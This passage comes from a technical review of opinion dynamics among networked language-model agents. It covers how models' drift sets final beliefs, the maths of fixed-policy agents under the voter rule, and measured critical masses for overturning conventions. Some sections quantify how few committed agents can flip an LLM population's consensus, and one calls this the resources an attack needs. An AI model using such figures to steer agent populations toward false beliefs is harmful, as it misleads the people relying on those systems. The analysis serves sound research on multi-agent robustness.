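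Averaging can never widen the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group. If agents can adopt opinions outside the range of those they see, the gap can grow, and a connected network no longer guarantees agreement. Dhayalkar ran live groups of 12 agents and found that the gap grew in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model. The gap never grew under averaging with the same schedule of meetings.

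Between 5% and 24% of the updates moved away from the peer, but this probably overstates how often models reject a peer's view, because the first answer in the chat history was not the model's own. A model that would rate a claim as true on its own, but whose chat history shows it answering 50%, may answer 80% after hearing 20% because it is returning to its own estimate. In tests without a peer, models also changed their answers when asked again. Dhayalkar corrected for this in a separate count of answers that fell outside the range between the agent's answer and the peer's. These made up 22% to 68% of updates. When only changes against the model's drift without a peer are counted, the share falls to between 4% and 13% in seven of the models and 38% in the smallest.

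There is independent evidence that some of this movement is real. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model classified short texts on its own, then saw a peer's opposite answer and explanation. The models usually moved strongly towards the peer's answer, but on average they became more attached to their own in about 7% of exchanges on sentiment, 12% on common-sense questions and 15% on sarcasm. In this study the first answer was the model's own, although being asked twice could still have strengthened it. How far a model moved depended more on which model it was than on which model the peer was.

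### Where 10,000 beliefs end up

Dhayalkar turned the measured responses into a table for each model and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. In each round, every agent heard one random neighbour and looked up its new belief in the table, interpolating between the measured values. The simulations covered 27 networks, three starting averages, four claims and several shares of fixed-policy agents, for a total of 1,620 runs per model.

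For all eight models, the number of links per agent and the network's algebraic connectivity explained about 0% of the variation in the final average belief. Algebraic connectivity is zero if the network is split into separate parts and rises as the network becomes harder to split. The starting average and the share of fixed-policy agents together explained at most 23%. Much of the rest presumably came from differences between the claims.

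Each model's own drift had a much larger effect. When two Qwen2.5 1.5B agents exchanged estimates, their average belief rose by about 10 percentage points, whether the claim was true or false. If that drift stayed constant, a population starting at 30% would reach certainty in seven rounds. In the simulations, the drift weakened at high levels of belief, but the final average was still between 84% and 95%, depending on the wording of the messages. Llama 3.1 8B's average belief rose by 19 points on true claims and fell by 9 on false ones, so its populations tended to reach the correct conclusion. Populations of four models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, usually ended up believing false claims. However, the simulations used only two false claims, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that humans use only 10% of their brains.

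The wording of messages affected the final average even when the number in the message stayed the same. In Gemma 3 4B populations, the average was 81% when agents stated their estimates neutrally and 48% when they said they were certain. Confident wording lowered the average in seven of the eight models.

In predicting live agents' next answers, averaging made errors 1.3 to 4 times as large as the lookup tables did. The live groups of 12 also supported the main result. Changing the network shifted their final belief in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, compared with up to 82 points for changing the model.

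### Do the two results conflict?

| | Passaro and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent holds | a memory of five exchanges about two words | one probability |
| Models | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 | eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters |
| End of a run | 98% of recent interactions match, or 100,000 rounds | 30 rounds |
| Main measure | time to consensus | final average belief |
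| Effect of the network | up to 12 times slower, different winner in 2 of 42 cases | about 0% of the variation |

The two papers do not conflict on speed, because Dhayalkar tested whether connectivity affected agents' final beliefs, not how long they took to agree. Their results mostly agree on the end point, since the network left the usual winner unchanged in 40 of Passaro and colleagues' 42 cases. The other two cases contradict the title of Dhayalkar's paper.

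Dhayalkar's result on connectivity also conflicts less with averaging theory than it appears to. If agents influence one another equally, averaging preserves the starting average on any connected network, so even perfect averagers would show no effect of connectivity on the final average. Connectivity determines how quickly their opinions converge. The starting average predicts little, however, and that does contradict the theory.

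One experiment measured both speed and end point. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici and colleagues let 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discuss topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Averaging theory predicted whether a group would end up for, neutral or against with 32% accuracy, no better than guessing. Yet it predicted the speed of agreement well. Disagreement should halve every

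ln 2 / (−ln μ) rounds,

where μ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the table of weights that agents give one another. Poorly connected networks have a larger μ. At μ = 0.8 the halving time is 3.1 rounds, and at μ = 0.9 it is 6.6. The measured times were close to this formula. But μ also rises when agents give more weight to their own opinions, and the prompts varied that weight, so the match is not evidence about links alone. Separately, groups with more links did agree faster.

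A small change to averaging explains how the network can affect speed without affecting the end point. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, fitted several classical models to discussions among 30 agents about climate change, vaccines and gun control. Their fullest model without a preference for like-minded neighbours is

next opinion = s × own opinion + n × neighbours' average + a × own starting opinion + c × b,

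where the four weights sum to 1 and b is an opinion towards which all agents drift. Adding this bias reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Anchoring agents to their starting opinions added little, as did giving more weight to like-minded neighbours. Fitting a separate weight for every link barely improved predictions, so most of the fitted behaviour belonged to the model and topic rather than to a particular network.

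For Qwen3 agents discussing vaccines, the weights were about s = 0.61, n = 0.17 and c = 0.22, with a close to zero. If all agents hold the same opinion, they close 22% of the remaining distance to b in each time interval, whatever the network. Differences between agents shrink to about 60% of their size per interval in a fully connected population, but only to about 78% between groups with almost no links to each other. The network therefore affects how fast differences disappear, but the population ends at b in either case. The bias term may also reflect the prompts and how the researchers scored opinions, so b is not necessarily the model's own opinion.

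Averaging without a bias can still describe discussions in which language models have no strong prior view. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had five agents discuss the character of a fictional person called Noah. Averaging fitted DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly and Mistral Large agents worst. This is a weak test, because the averaging model had 20 adjustable weights for 20 rounds of discussion. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) included a harder test of a version of averaging that anchors agents to their starting opinions. This version described whole discussions well, but was less accurate when fitted to early rounds and used to predict later ones.

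Small distortions can add up in larger models too. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that all four distorted the strength of the beliefs that agents passed on. In easily swayed populations, one-sided distortions grew into a confident but wrong consensus. Anchoring agents to their initial views absorbed much of the error. Probine and colleagues found almost no such anchoring in ordinary discussions, so designers would probably have to add it.

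### Groups and memory

The network can affect the outcome more strongly if it determines whether agents start out linked to others who share their view. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) divided 100 agents into supporters and opponents of the claim that a ship remains the same after all its parts have been replaced. Some networks linked agents only to opponents, some only to agents who shared their view, and the rest had a mix of both kinds of link. Llama 3.2 3B agents mostly moved towards agreement with the claim if they had links to opponents, but remained divided if they did not. Gemma 3 4B agents hardly changed their views on any network.

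This changed when Cau and colleagues also told each agent how opinions were distributed among its neighbours. When 10 of 100 Gemma agents initially agreed with the claim, their view now spread widely, but only in the network where every link ran between the two camps. In the other networks, the majority view prevailed. The network therefore has little effect on agents that ignore their peers, but a single change to the prompt can make it matter. Dhayalkar varied the average starting belief but not whether like-minded agents started as neighbours, so could not have detected this effect. However, Cau and colleagues used only one network for each degree of separation, so some of the differences could come from the particular networks.

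The effect of memory also depends on group structure. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran 432 naming games among 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents with ten letters to choose from. They used eight networks in which every agent had three neighbours. Four had tight clusters with long paths between them, and the other four were well mixed. Agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions.

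A population settled when the number of letters in use stopped changing, which could happen without consensus. Lengthening the agents' memory from 2 to 10 interactions increased the time to settle in well-mixed networks from 419 to 615 pairwise interactions (about 26 to 38 rounds of 16 interactions), but reduced it in clustered networks from 926 to 190 (about 58 to 12 rounds). Clustered networks kept more letters than well-mixed ones, and longer memory left more letters in use in both. Agents tended to choose the letter their recent partners had used most, so a long memory helped each cluster keep its own choice. Agents that connected different clusters received conflicting signals and matched their partners less often.

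Agents can therefore coordinate well with their neighbours while the population remains divided. In the clustered networks, 89% to 94% of late interactions succeeded even though several letters often survived. In larger populations, the match rate can be even higher when the population is completely split. Suppose 10,000 agents have four neighbours each and form two equal groups that use different words, with 100 of the 20,000 links running between the groups. If every link is equally likely to be used, 99.5% of interactions match, which is above the 98% threshold that Passaro and colleagues use for consensus. Their random networks have no such groups, so this is unlikely to affect their results, but measuring consensus in a population divided into teams requires directly counting the behaviours still in use.

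## Can fixed-policy agents keep a minority behaviour alive among pure copiers?

Fixed-policy agents can keep a minority behaviour alive under the voter rule, but only if the majority behaviour has fixed-policy agents too. If all the fixed agents use tabs, every free agent eventually uses tabs, however rare tabs were at the start. If some fixed agents use tabs and others use spaces, a fully connected population never reaches consensus. On average, the free agents divide in the same proportion as the fixed ones, and the number of fixed agents determines how much the split varies around that average.

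Below, n counts only the free agents. A fixed agent does nothing when its turn comes, so each free agent still updates once per round on average.

### Fixed agents on one side only

Suppose 1,000 free agents all use spaces and a single fixed agent uses tabs. The free agents can't settle permanently on spaces, because any of them may copy the fixed agent. They can settle permanently on tabs, and they eventually will, because some sequence of copies leads there from every mixture. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, show that on any network, a free agent is certain to end up with a behaviour if all the fixed agents that can influence it, directly or through others, share that behaviour. Someone who fixes a few agents on a rare file format to preserve variety will therefore eventually convert everyone to that format.

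The backward-moving markers used earlier also determine how long the takeover takes. As Acemoglu and colleagues explain, a marker stops when it reaches a fixed agent. When all free agents start with spaces, an agent has tabs if and only if its marker has reached a fixed agent, so the takeover is complete once every marker has stopped.

Suppose there are a fixed agents and k moving markers. Each marker moves about once per round. It lands on a fixed agent with probability a/(n − 1 + a) and on another moving marker with probability (k − 1)/(n − 1 + a). Either event leaves one fewer moving marker, so the mean wait for the next one is (n − 1 + a)/[k(k − 1 + a)] rounds. Adding up these waits gives

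mean takeover time = (n − 1 + a) × Σ 1/[k(k − 1 + a)], for k from 1 to n.

With one fixed agent, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which approaches π²/6, so the takeover takes about 1.64n rounds. With a fixed agents, where a is at least 2, the sum approaches (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(a − 1))/(a − 1). For ten fixed agents, the takeover takes about 0.31n rounds.

| Fixed agents, all using tabs | Rounds until tabs average half of 1,000 free agents | Mean rounds until all 1,000 use tabs |
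|---|---|---|
| 1 | 693 | 1,644 |
| 2 | 347 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 139 | 522 |
| 10 | 70 | 316 |
| 100 | 8 | 56 |

The middle column uses the expected share of free agents that have joined after t rounds, 1 − exp[−at/(n − 1 + a)]. Going from one fixed agent to ten makes this early growth about ten times as fast, but the full takeover only about five times as fast. Takeover time also varies widely between runs. With one fixed agent, its standard deviation is about 1,040 rounds, mainly because the last marker alone takes 1,000 rounds on average to reach the fixed agent.

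In a large population, a slow takeover can look like a stable minority. One fixed agent among a million free agents needs about 1.6 million rounds to convert them all. After 1,000 rounds, it has converted about 1,000 of them on average, or 0.1% of the population.

A takeover is certain in a finite population, but not always in an infinite one. *Role of Zealots on the Adaptive Voter Model* (Cheung, Liu and Szeto, 2021) cites Mauro Mobilia's result that a single fixed agent cannot convert everyone on an infinite lattice with more than two dimensions. There, some markers wander away and never reach the fixed agent.

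### Fixed agents on both sides

Now suppose that there are fixed agents on both sides, with a of them using tabs and b using spaces. The free agents may all agree for a moment, but sooner or later one of them copies a fixed agent from the other side. The number k of free agents using tabs therefore never stops changing, but in the long run it has each possible value for a definite fraction of the time, π(k).

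Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, derive these fractions by balancing flows. Because k changes by at most one per step, it must rise from k to k + 1 as often as it falls from k + 1 to k. For a rise, one of the n − k free agents with spaces must copy one of the k + a agents with tabs. For a fall from k + 1, one of the k + 1 free agents with tabs must copy one of the n − k − 1 + b agents with spaces. The common denominators cancel, which leaves

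π(k) × (n − k)(k + a) = π(k + 1) × (k + 1)(n − k − 1 + b).

This equation gives every π(k) in terms of π(0), and the fractions must add up to 1. The solution is the beta-binomial distribution,

π(k) = C(a + k − 1, k) × C(b + n − k − 1, n − k) / C(a + b + n − 1, n),

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items out of x. The average share of free agents using tabs is a/(a + b), and the variance of that share is

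[ab/(a + b)²] × (n + a + b)/[n(a + b + 1)].

The starting state does not appear in these formulas, so its effect eventually disappears. Inertia, where all agents skip the same proportion of their chances to copy, slows the population's changes but does not alter its long-run distribution.

With one fixed agent on each side, the balance equation reduces to π(k) = π(k + 1). Every split is then equally likely, so a population of 1,000 free agents spends about 0.1% of the time at each of the 1,001 possible values of k. The share using tabs averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Both behaviours survive, but which one is in the minority changes over time, and one or the other is below 10% for about a fifth of the time.

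With ten fixed agents on each side, the average share of free agents using tabs is still 50%, but the standard deviation is only 11 percentage points. When 200 of the 1,000 free agents use tabs, a rise to 201 is slightly more likely than a fall to 199. This small advantage applies at every step, so 95% of the time the share stays between about 28% and 72%.

One fixed agent on tabs against 99 on spaces keeps tabs alive among 1,000 free agents, with short interruptions. On average, 1% of the free agents, or ten, use tabs. Half the time seven or fewer do, and 9% of the time (99/1,099) none do. Each absence lasts about 1.1 rounds on average before a free agent copies the fixed tabs agent again, and tabs then keep at least one free adopter for an average of about 11 rounds. With two fixed agents on tabs and 98 on spaces, absences take up 0.8% of the time. A larger population also helps, because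 1% of it is more agents. With a million free agents and one fixed agent against 99, tabs have no free adopter 0.01% of the time.

A behaviour with more fixed agents than its rival can still be the less common one at times. With six fixed agents on tabs and four on spaces, tabs average 60% in a large population and hold the majority about 75% of the time. Spaces lead about a quarter of the time, even with millions of free agents. Braha and de Aguiar prove that, in the limit of infinitely many free agents, the side with more fixed agents holds the majority for a larger fraction of the time than its average share. This need not hold in small populations.

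The method extends to more than two behaviours. Ramirez, San Miguel and Galla (2022), in *Local and global ordering dynamics in multi-state voter models*, show that one fixed agent per behaviour is enough to sustain a mixture of any chosen set of behaviours. A behaviour without a fixed agent still dies out. If ten behaviours have one fixed agent each, an average of 10% of the free agents hold each one. In a population of 1,000, no free agent holds a given behaviour about 0.9% of the time.

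### Why the number of fixed agents counts

The spread hardly depends on the size of the population, and two markers are enough to explain why. Pick two free agents and follow their markers backwards. When one of the markers moves, it has one chance in n − 1 + a + b of landing on the other marker, and a + b chances of landing on a fixed agent. The markers therefore merge before either reaches a fixed agent with probability

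1/(1 + a + b).

Adding free agents makes the two markers less likely to meet at each step, and makes them less likely to reach a fixed agent by the same proportion. The probability that the markers merge before either reaches a fixed agent therefore doesn't depend on the number of free agents, n. If they merge, the two agents have the same behaviour. Otherwise, their behaviours are independent draws from the fixed agents. The probability of a merger therefore equals the correlation between the behaviours of any two free agents, which in a large population determines how much the overall share of each behaviour fluctuates.

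| Fixed agents on each side | Standard deviation, 1,000 free agents | Standard deviation, 1 million free agents | Time with either behaviour below 10%, large population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.9 points | 28.9 points | 20% |
| 2 | 22.4 points | 22.4 points | 5.6% |
| 5 | 15.2 points | 15.1 points | 0.2% |
| 10 | 11.0 points | 10.9 points | less than 0.001% |
| 50 | 5.2 points | 5.0 points | practically none |

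Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, had already found that the spread is proportional to 1/√Z, where Z is the number of fixed agents, not the number of voters. They wanted to explain why large democracies never reach consensus. In the US presidential elections they considered, from 1876 to 2004, the winner's share stayed between 47.8% and 61.05%. Their model can produce similar swings, but they compared it with the election results only by eye, so the resemblance does not show that committed voters caused the pattern.

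This result is easy to confuse with another conclusion in their paper, that the fraction of fixed agents needed to keep the swings within a given limit falls as 1/√N, where N is the total population. The formula for the spread implies that the fraction falls faster, as 1/N. Keeping the standard deviation to about 5 points takes 100 fixed agents, 50 on each side, whether there are 10,000 free agents or a million. That is about 1% of the smaller population and 0.01% of the larger. If the fraction fell only as 1/√N, the larger population would need 1,000 fixed agents.

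The share of fixed agents does affect how quickly the population approaches its long-run mean. On average, a deviation from that mean shrinks by 63% in (n − 1 + a + b)/(a + b) rounds. With ten fixed agents on each side, this takes 51 rounds for 1,000 free agents and about 50,000 rounds for a million. The two populations eventually show almost the same swings, but the starting state affects the larger one for about 1,000 times as long.

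More fixed agents also make extreme splits very rare. Mobilia and colleagues estimate that the mean time until one side first leads by a margin m grows exponentially with m² times the number of fixed agents. Fixed agents keep a behaviour alive, but the free agents who adopt it keep changing. On a square lattice of 1,000 agents, with five fixed on each side, free agents changed behaviour about once every five rounds.

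### Where the fixed agents are

On other networks, the positions of the fixed agents matter as well as their number. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the fraction of time a free agent uses tabs equals the probability that its marker reaches a fixed agent that uses tabs before one that uses spaces. On a line with a fixed tabs agent at one end and a fixed spaces agent at the other, this probability falls evenly from the tabs end to the spaces end. With nine free agents in between, the one next to the tabs end uses tabs 90% of the time, the middle one 50%, and the one next to the spaces end 10%.

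Even with fixed agents on both sides, a minority behaviour survives among the free agents only if some of them can reach one of its fixed agents without passing through a fixed agent of the other side. On a star where the centre is fixed on spaces and one outer agent is fixed on tabs, every free agent ends up with spaces, because the free agents copy only the centre. If the centre is free and both fixed agents are on the outside, each free agent spends half its time on each behaviour.

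Two fully connected groups joined by a single link have the opposite effect. Suppose each group has 500 agents, with one agent fixed on tabs in the first group and one fixed on spaces in the second. By Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, an ordinary free agent shows the other group's behaviour only 0.2% of the time. The population therefore stays split nearly evenly, whereas in a single fully connected population the same two fixed agents would make every split equally likely. The single link, which only delays consensus when there are no fixed agents, helps to sustain this split.

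The distance between fixed agents also matters on a lattice. Mobilia and colleagues simulated a square lattice with one fixed agent for each behaviour. When the two were next to each other, their effects largely cancelled and the population was usually close to consensus on one behaviour or the other. When they were as far apart as possible, intermediate splits were much more common. Markers that start far from two adjacent fixed agents take a long time to reach them and often merge on the way, so large parts of the population copy the same source. When the fixed agents are far apart, each influences the agents around it.

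On a ring, the order of the fixed agents also matters. A stretch of free agents between two fixed tabs agents eventually uses only tabs and never changes again. Between a fixed tabs agent and a fixed spaces agent, the free agents eventually split into one tabs group and one spaces group, and the boundary between them keeps moving back and forth. With 20 evenly spaced fixed agents that alternate between tabs and spaces, the standard deviation of the overall share is about 6.5 points, compared with 11 in a fully connected population, because the boundaries in different stretches move independently.

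In well-mixed networks, exact position matters less. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that most free agents are influenced nearly equally if markers spread through the network long before they reach a fixed agent. This includes many random networks, even some with hubs. The number of links still matters, because a wandering marker visits agents roughly in proportion to their degree. A fixed hub with 100 neighbours should therefore balance about 25 fixed agents with four neighbours each. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) also recommends well-connected agents as fixed agents, but it relies on a rule of thumb and uses a model in which agents average opinions.

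Fixed agents have much more influence when every free agent can copy them but has few other agents to copy. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model*, calculate that this multiplies the effective number of fixed agents by about (n − 1)/d, where d is the average number of free neighbours. With 1,000 free agents, ten free neighbours each and one fixed agent per side, each fixed agent counts as about 100. An updating agent then copies one of the two fixed agents one time in six, compared with about one in 500 in a fully connected population. The standard deviation falls from 29 points to about 4.

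Fixed agents do less to keep a minority behaviour alive when they influence only part of a population. *Zealots in multi-state noisy voter models* (Khalil and Galla, 2020) shows that such agents act like a fractional number of agents that influence the whole population. With half a fixed agent on each side, one of the two behaviours would be below 10% about 41% of the time, twice as often as with one whole agent on each side.

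These results all assume that links do not depend on the agents' behaviour. If agents seek out peers who share their behaviour, the share of fixed agents can matter more than their number. Cheung and colleagues study a model in which an agent redraws its links before each update, connecting to each agent with the same behaviour with probability q and to each agent with the other behaviour with probability 1 − q. At q = 0.7, if 60% of the population uses tabs, a spaces agent copies tabs with probability 39% instead of 60%. A tabs agent copies spaces with probability 22% instead of 40%, so the majority tends to grow, much as it does when agents follow the majority.

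To keep a large population near an even split, each side then needs a share of fixed agents above

1/2 − 1/(4q),

which is about 14% of the population when q = 0.7. If each side has only 10%, one behaviour takes the lead with about 77% of all agents. The wait before the lead changes hands grows exponentially with the size of the population. The minority still has free adopters, about 13% of the population, so falling below the threshold costs it its equal standing but does not eliminate it.

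### Random switching does the same job

Occasional random choices can replace fixed agents altogether. In a fully connected population, a free agent that copies a randomly chosen fixed agent gets tabs with probability a/(a + b), whatever the other free agents are doing. The free agents would behave in exactly the same way without any fixed agents if each updating agent made a random choice with those odds with probability

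ε = (a + b)/(n − 1 + a + b),

and otherwise copied another free agent. For 1,000 free agents, ten fixed agents on each side are equivalent to random choices in about 2% of updates. One on each side is equivalent to 0.2%.

The size of the population matters much more for random choices than for fixed agents. If every agent makes an even random choice in 1% of its updates, the equivalent number of fixed agents grows with n:

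| Free agents | Equivalent fixed agents on each side | Standard deviation of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 36 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 15 points |
| 10,000 | 50 | 5 points |

Small populations with such lapses therefore spend much of their time near consensus, while large ones stay close to an even split. Lapses can also outweigh the influence of a few real fixed agents. In the rates that Khalil and Galla use, the effects of lapses and fixed agents add together. Among 10,000 agents that choose at random 1% of the time, adding one agent fixed on tabs raises the average share of tabs from 50% to only about 50.5%.

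In genetics, random switching is called mutation. In the Moran process (Patrick Moran, 1958), the population size stays constant while offspring replace randomly chosen individuals and sometimes mutate. In the version that Braha and de Aguiar use, an offspring is equally likely to inherit a gene variant from the individual it replaces or from a random partner. They prove in their 2026 paper that this process matches the voter model with fixed agents for any number of variants, as long as the chance of mutating into a given variant does not depend on the original one.

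The match gives a precise threshold for diversity, at one fixed agent per variant. At this point, every possible division of the population among the variants is equally likely. Below it, one variant dominates most of the time, and above it the variants usually coexist at substantial shares. With v variants, the corresponding chance of mutating into any particular other variant is

1/(2n − 2 + v).

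For two variants this is 1/(2n), or 0.05% in a population of 1,000. The figure is lower than the 0.2% in the voter version because it includes only mutations towards one variant, and offspring inherit from a partner only half the time. Khalil and Galla note that with two behaviours and equal numbers of fixed agents on each side, random switching cannot cause a transition from dominance to coexistence. One fixed agent on each side already puts the population at the threshold, and any random switching moves it further towards coexistence.

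Sparse random links amplify the effect of fixed agents that everyone can copy, but not the effect of mutation, because an individual's chance of mutating does not depend on how many neighbours it has. Other features of the network shift the threshold. Braha and de Aguiar simulated 201 individuals with three variants. In networks with hubs, one variant dominated more often than the formula predicts, which fits the earlier finding that hubs speed up drift. On a ring where each individual had two neighbours, diversity remained high even at mutation rates below the predicted threshold, because different variants occupied different stretches of the ring. On a ring with ten neighbours each, redirecting about 10% of the links at random brought the results close to those of a fully connected network when the mutation rate was above or below the threshold. At the threshold itself, even 20% was not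 enough.

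## Do fixed-policy agents work the same way among language-model agents?

Fixed-policy agents usually affect language-model agents differently than they affect pure copiers. If the free agents follow the majority, a small share of fixed agents converts only a few of them, but a larger share converts almost all. The smallest share that overturns an established consensus is called the critical mass. In experiments it ranges from about one agent in 10,000 to the entire population, depending on the model, the behaviour and the network. Pure copying has no such threshold, because even a single fixed agent eventually converts everyone.

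### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose everyone uses tabs, and a share p of the agents then becomes fixed on spaces. Let m be the share of free agents using tabs minus the share using spaces. A free agent that looks at the whole population sees a difference of (1 − p)m − p, because the fixed agents all use spaces.

Under the voter rule, m changes by an average of −p(1 + m) per round. This is negative for any p above zero until no free agent uses tabs, so nothing holds the majority in place. With the S-shaped response curve described earlier, the free agents settle where

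m = tanh(β[(1 − p)m − p]).

At β = 2 with no fixed agents, about 2.1% of free agents use spaces at any moment. Fixing 5% of the population on spaces raises this share only to 3.4%, because a free agent that switches to spaces still sees a large majority for tabs and usually switches back. The share is 5.9% with 10% fixed agents and 12% with 15%. Above about 16%, the equation no longer has a solution with tabs in the majority, and the free agents move to spaces until about 98% of them use spaces.

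| β | Free agents using spaces, no fixed agents | With 5% fixed agents | Critical mass | Free agents using spaces just below the critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.1% | 11% | 9% | 24% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 3.4% | 16% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 24% | 13% |
| 3.5 | 0.09% | 0.19% | 27% | 11% |

These figures are calculations for large populations, not experimental results. As β rises, the critical mass approaches 50%, because the agents then follow whichever behaviour is more common.

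Below the critical mass, fixed agents add few free adopters. In a population of 1,000 with β = 2, 50 fixed agents add about 12 free adopters to the 20 or so who would use spaces anyway. At β = 3.5, they raise the average number of free adopters from about 0.9 to 1.8. The minority behaviour then has no free adopters about 17% of the time, compared with about 40% without fixed agents.

A finite population can also flip by chance below the critical mass, but the average wait grows exponentially with the population's size. At β = 2 and with 5% fixed agents, the wait doubles for about every four free agents added, so a group of 20 may flip eventually but a group of 1,000 practically never will.

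### A preference creates two thresholds

If the agents prefer one behaviour, the critical mass depends on which behaviour they currently share. With β = 2 and a bias of h = 0.2, the same calculation gives a critical mass of 28% for overturning the preferred behaviour and 4% for overturning the other.

De Marzo and colleagues derived this threshold with the bias included and tested it on nine language models. They placed 50 free agents with up to 30 fixed agents, which all took the same side, and changed the number of fixed agents in steps until the free agents' majority flipped. They then reversed the process. The observed flipping points clustered around the predicted ones, and in some cases fewer than 10% fixed agents were enough to flip the majority. But the free agents had only 50 steps to respond to each change. If a step is one agent's update, as in the paper's other simulations, that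 is a single round, so some flips may have come late.

A group can keep its new position after the fixed agents that caused the change have left. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 fixed agents to 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that favoured "gender self-identification". The group moved to "biological sex classification" and stayed there after the fixed agents left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, however, the 50 free agents returned to renewable energy after the fixed agents left, even when 225 had been added.

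Models also differ widely in how much peer disagreement it takes to change an individual agent's opinion. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while ChatGPT-4o-mini could change its opinion when only a minority disagreed. A single critical mass is therefore unlikely to apply to all language models.

### Benchmarks from the naming game and from people

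The best-known theoretical threshold for a committed minority to take over a population is about 10%. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues derived it in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011) for the classical naming game with two words, in which an agent can hold both words at once. The time to a complete takeover grows only as log N when more than 9.8% of the N agents are committed, but exponentially with N below that value, so a large population stays mixed for practically as long as anyone could observe it.

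For that mixed state, their equations predict that with 5% committed agents, about 1% of the free agents know only the committed agents' word and 6% know both. Just below the threshold, these shares are about 11% and 17%. As in the majority-following calculation, there is a sizeable minority among the free agents only close to the point where the majority collapses.

The 10% figure depends on the rules of the game. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) reports a threshold of about 7% when only the listener updates. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the threshold ranges from 10% to 40% when individuals differ in how committed they are. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that a smaller committed group is enough when the other agents start with more diverse opinions.

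The usual benchmark for people is 25%, from a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes how the researchers divided 194 participants into ten groups, each of which first agreed on a name for a face. The researchers then added bots that insisted on a different name and made up between 15% and 35% of the group.

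### Critical masses of language models

Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test with live language-model agents. They started each population in consensus on one of two names, with every agent's memory full of successful matches on that name, and then introduced agents that always used the other. Most populations had 24 agents, and the Llama 3 70B populations had 48. The critical mass, meaning the share of fixed-policy agents needed to overturn the consensus, ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B (one agent out of 48) to 67% for Llama 2 70B (16 out of 24).

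Pure copying would also produce a critical mass of one agent, given enough time. One fixed agent would need about 76 rounds on average to convert 47 voters. The high critical masses rule out pure copying, because under the voter rule three fixed agents in a population of 24 would convert the rest in about 16 rounds on average, well within the 30-round limit that Ashery and colleagues used for most models.

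That limit also affects the measured thresholds. If a given share of fixed agents would need 40 rounds to overturn a consensus, the result is recorded as a failure, so a longer experiment might find a lower critical mass. In groups this small, one fixed agent more or fewer changes their share by about four percentage points.

The name that usually wins from an empty start is also harder to overturn. Ashery and colleagues attribute this to how often agents depart from each consensus. After two successful matches on the stronger name, Llama 3.1 70B agents chose the other name 0.1% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the weaker name. A consensus on the weaker name therefore starts with more agents defecting to the name the fixed agents promote.

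Passaro and colleagues measured critical masses in populations of 10,000, using the extracted policies and networks described earlier. They defined the critical mass as the smallest share of fixed agents that overturned the consensus in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives the median across word pairs with the fixed agents placed at random. The preferred word is the one that wins in a fully connected population.

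| Model | Word to overturn | Four neighbours each | Almost no hubs | With hubs | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | preferred | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| | other | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | preferred | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| | other | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | preferred | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| | other | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
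| Phi-4 | preferred | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| | other | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |

The direction matters most for Llama. In six of nine word pairs, between 1 and 32 fixed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn a consensus on the word Llama did not prefer. In two other pairs, consensus on "her" or "short" collapsed without any fixed agents. The table omits these cases because they had no stable convention to overturn.

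For GPT-4o and Phi-4, sparse networks were easier to flip than fully connected ones. One likely reason is that fixed agents can make up half or more of a small neighbourhood even when they are rare overall. If 10% of agents are fixed and everyone has four random neighbours, about 5% of free agents have at least two fixed neighbours. These free agents hear the new word at least half the time, and can pass it on once they adopt it. For Llama's preferred words, fully connected networks were easier to flip, and QwQ's showed no clear trend.

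A consensus may be easier to overturn when agents have more than two options. Passaro and colleagues cite *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, September 2026) as finding that a larger set of conventions opens indirect routes from one consensus to another, which changes the resources an attack needs. For example, if a small number of fixed agents can move a population from A to C, and a small number can then move it from C to B, this route may need fewer agents at any one time than a direct push from A to B.

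### Hubs count for more

The position of the fixed agents can matter as much as the choice of model. Passaro and colleagues placed them on the best-connected agents, on random agents or on the least-connected agents. The median critical masses, pooled over all models and both directions, were:

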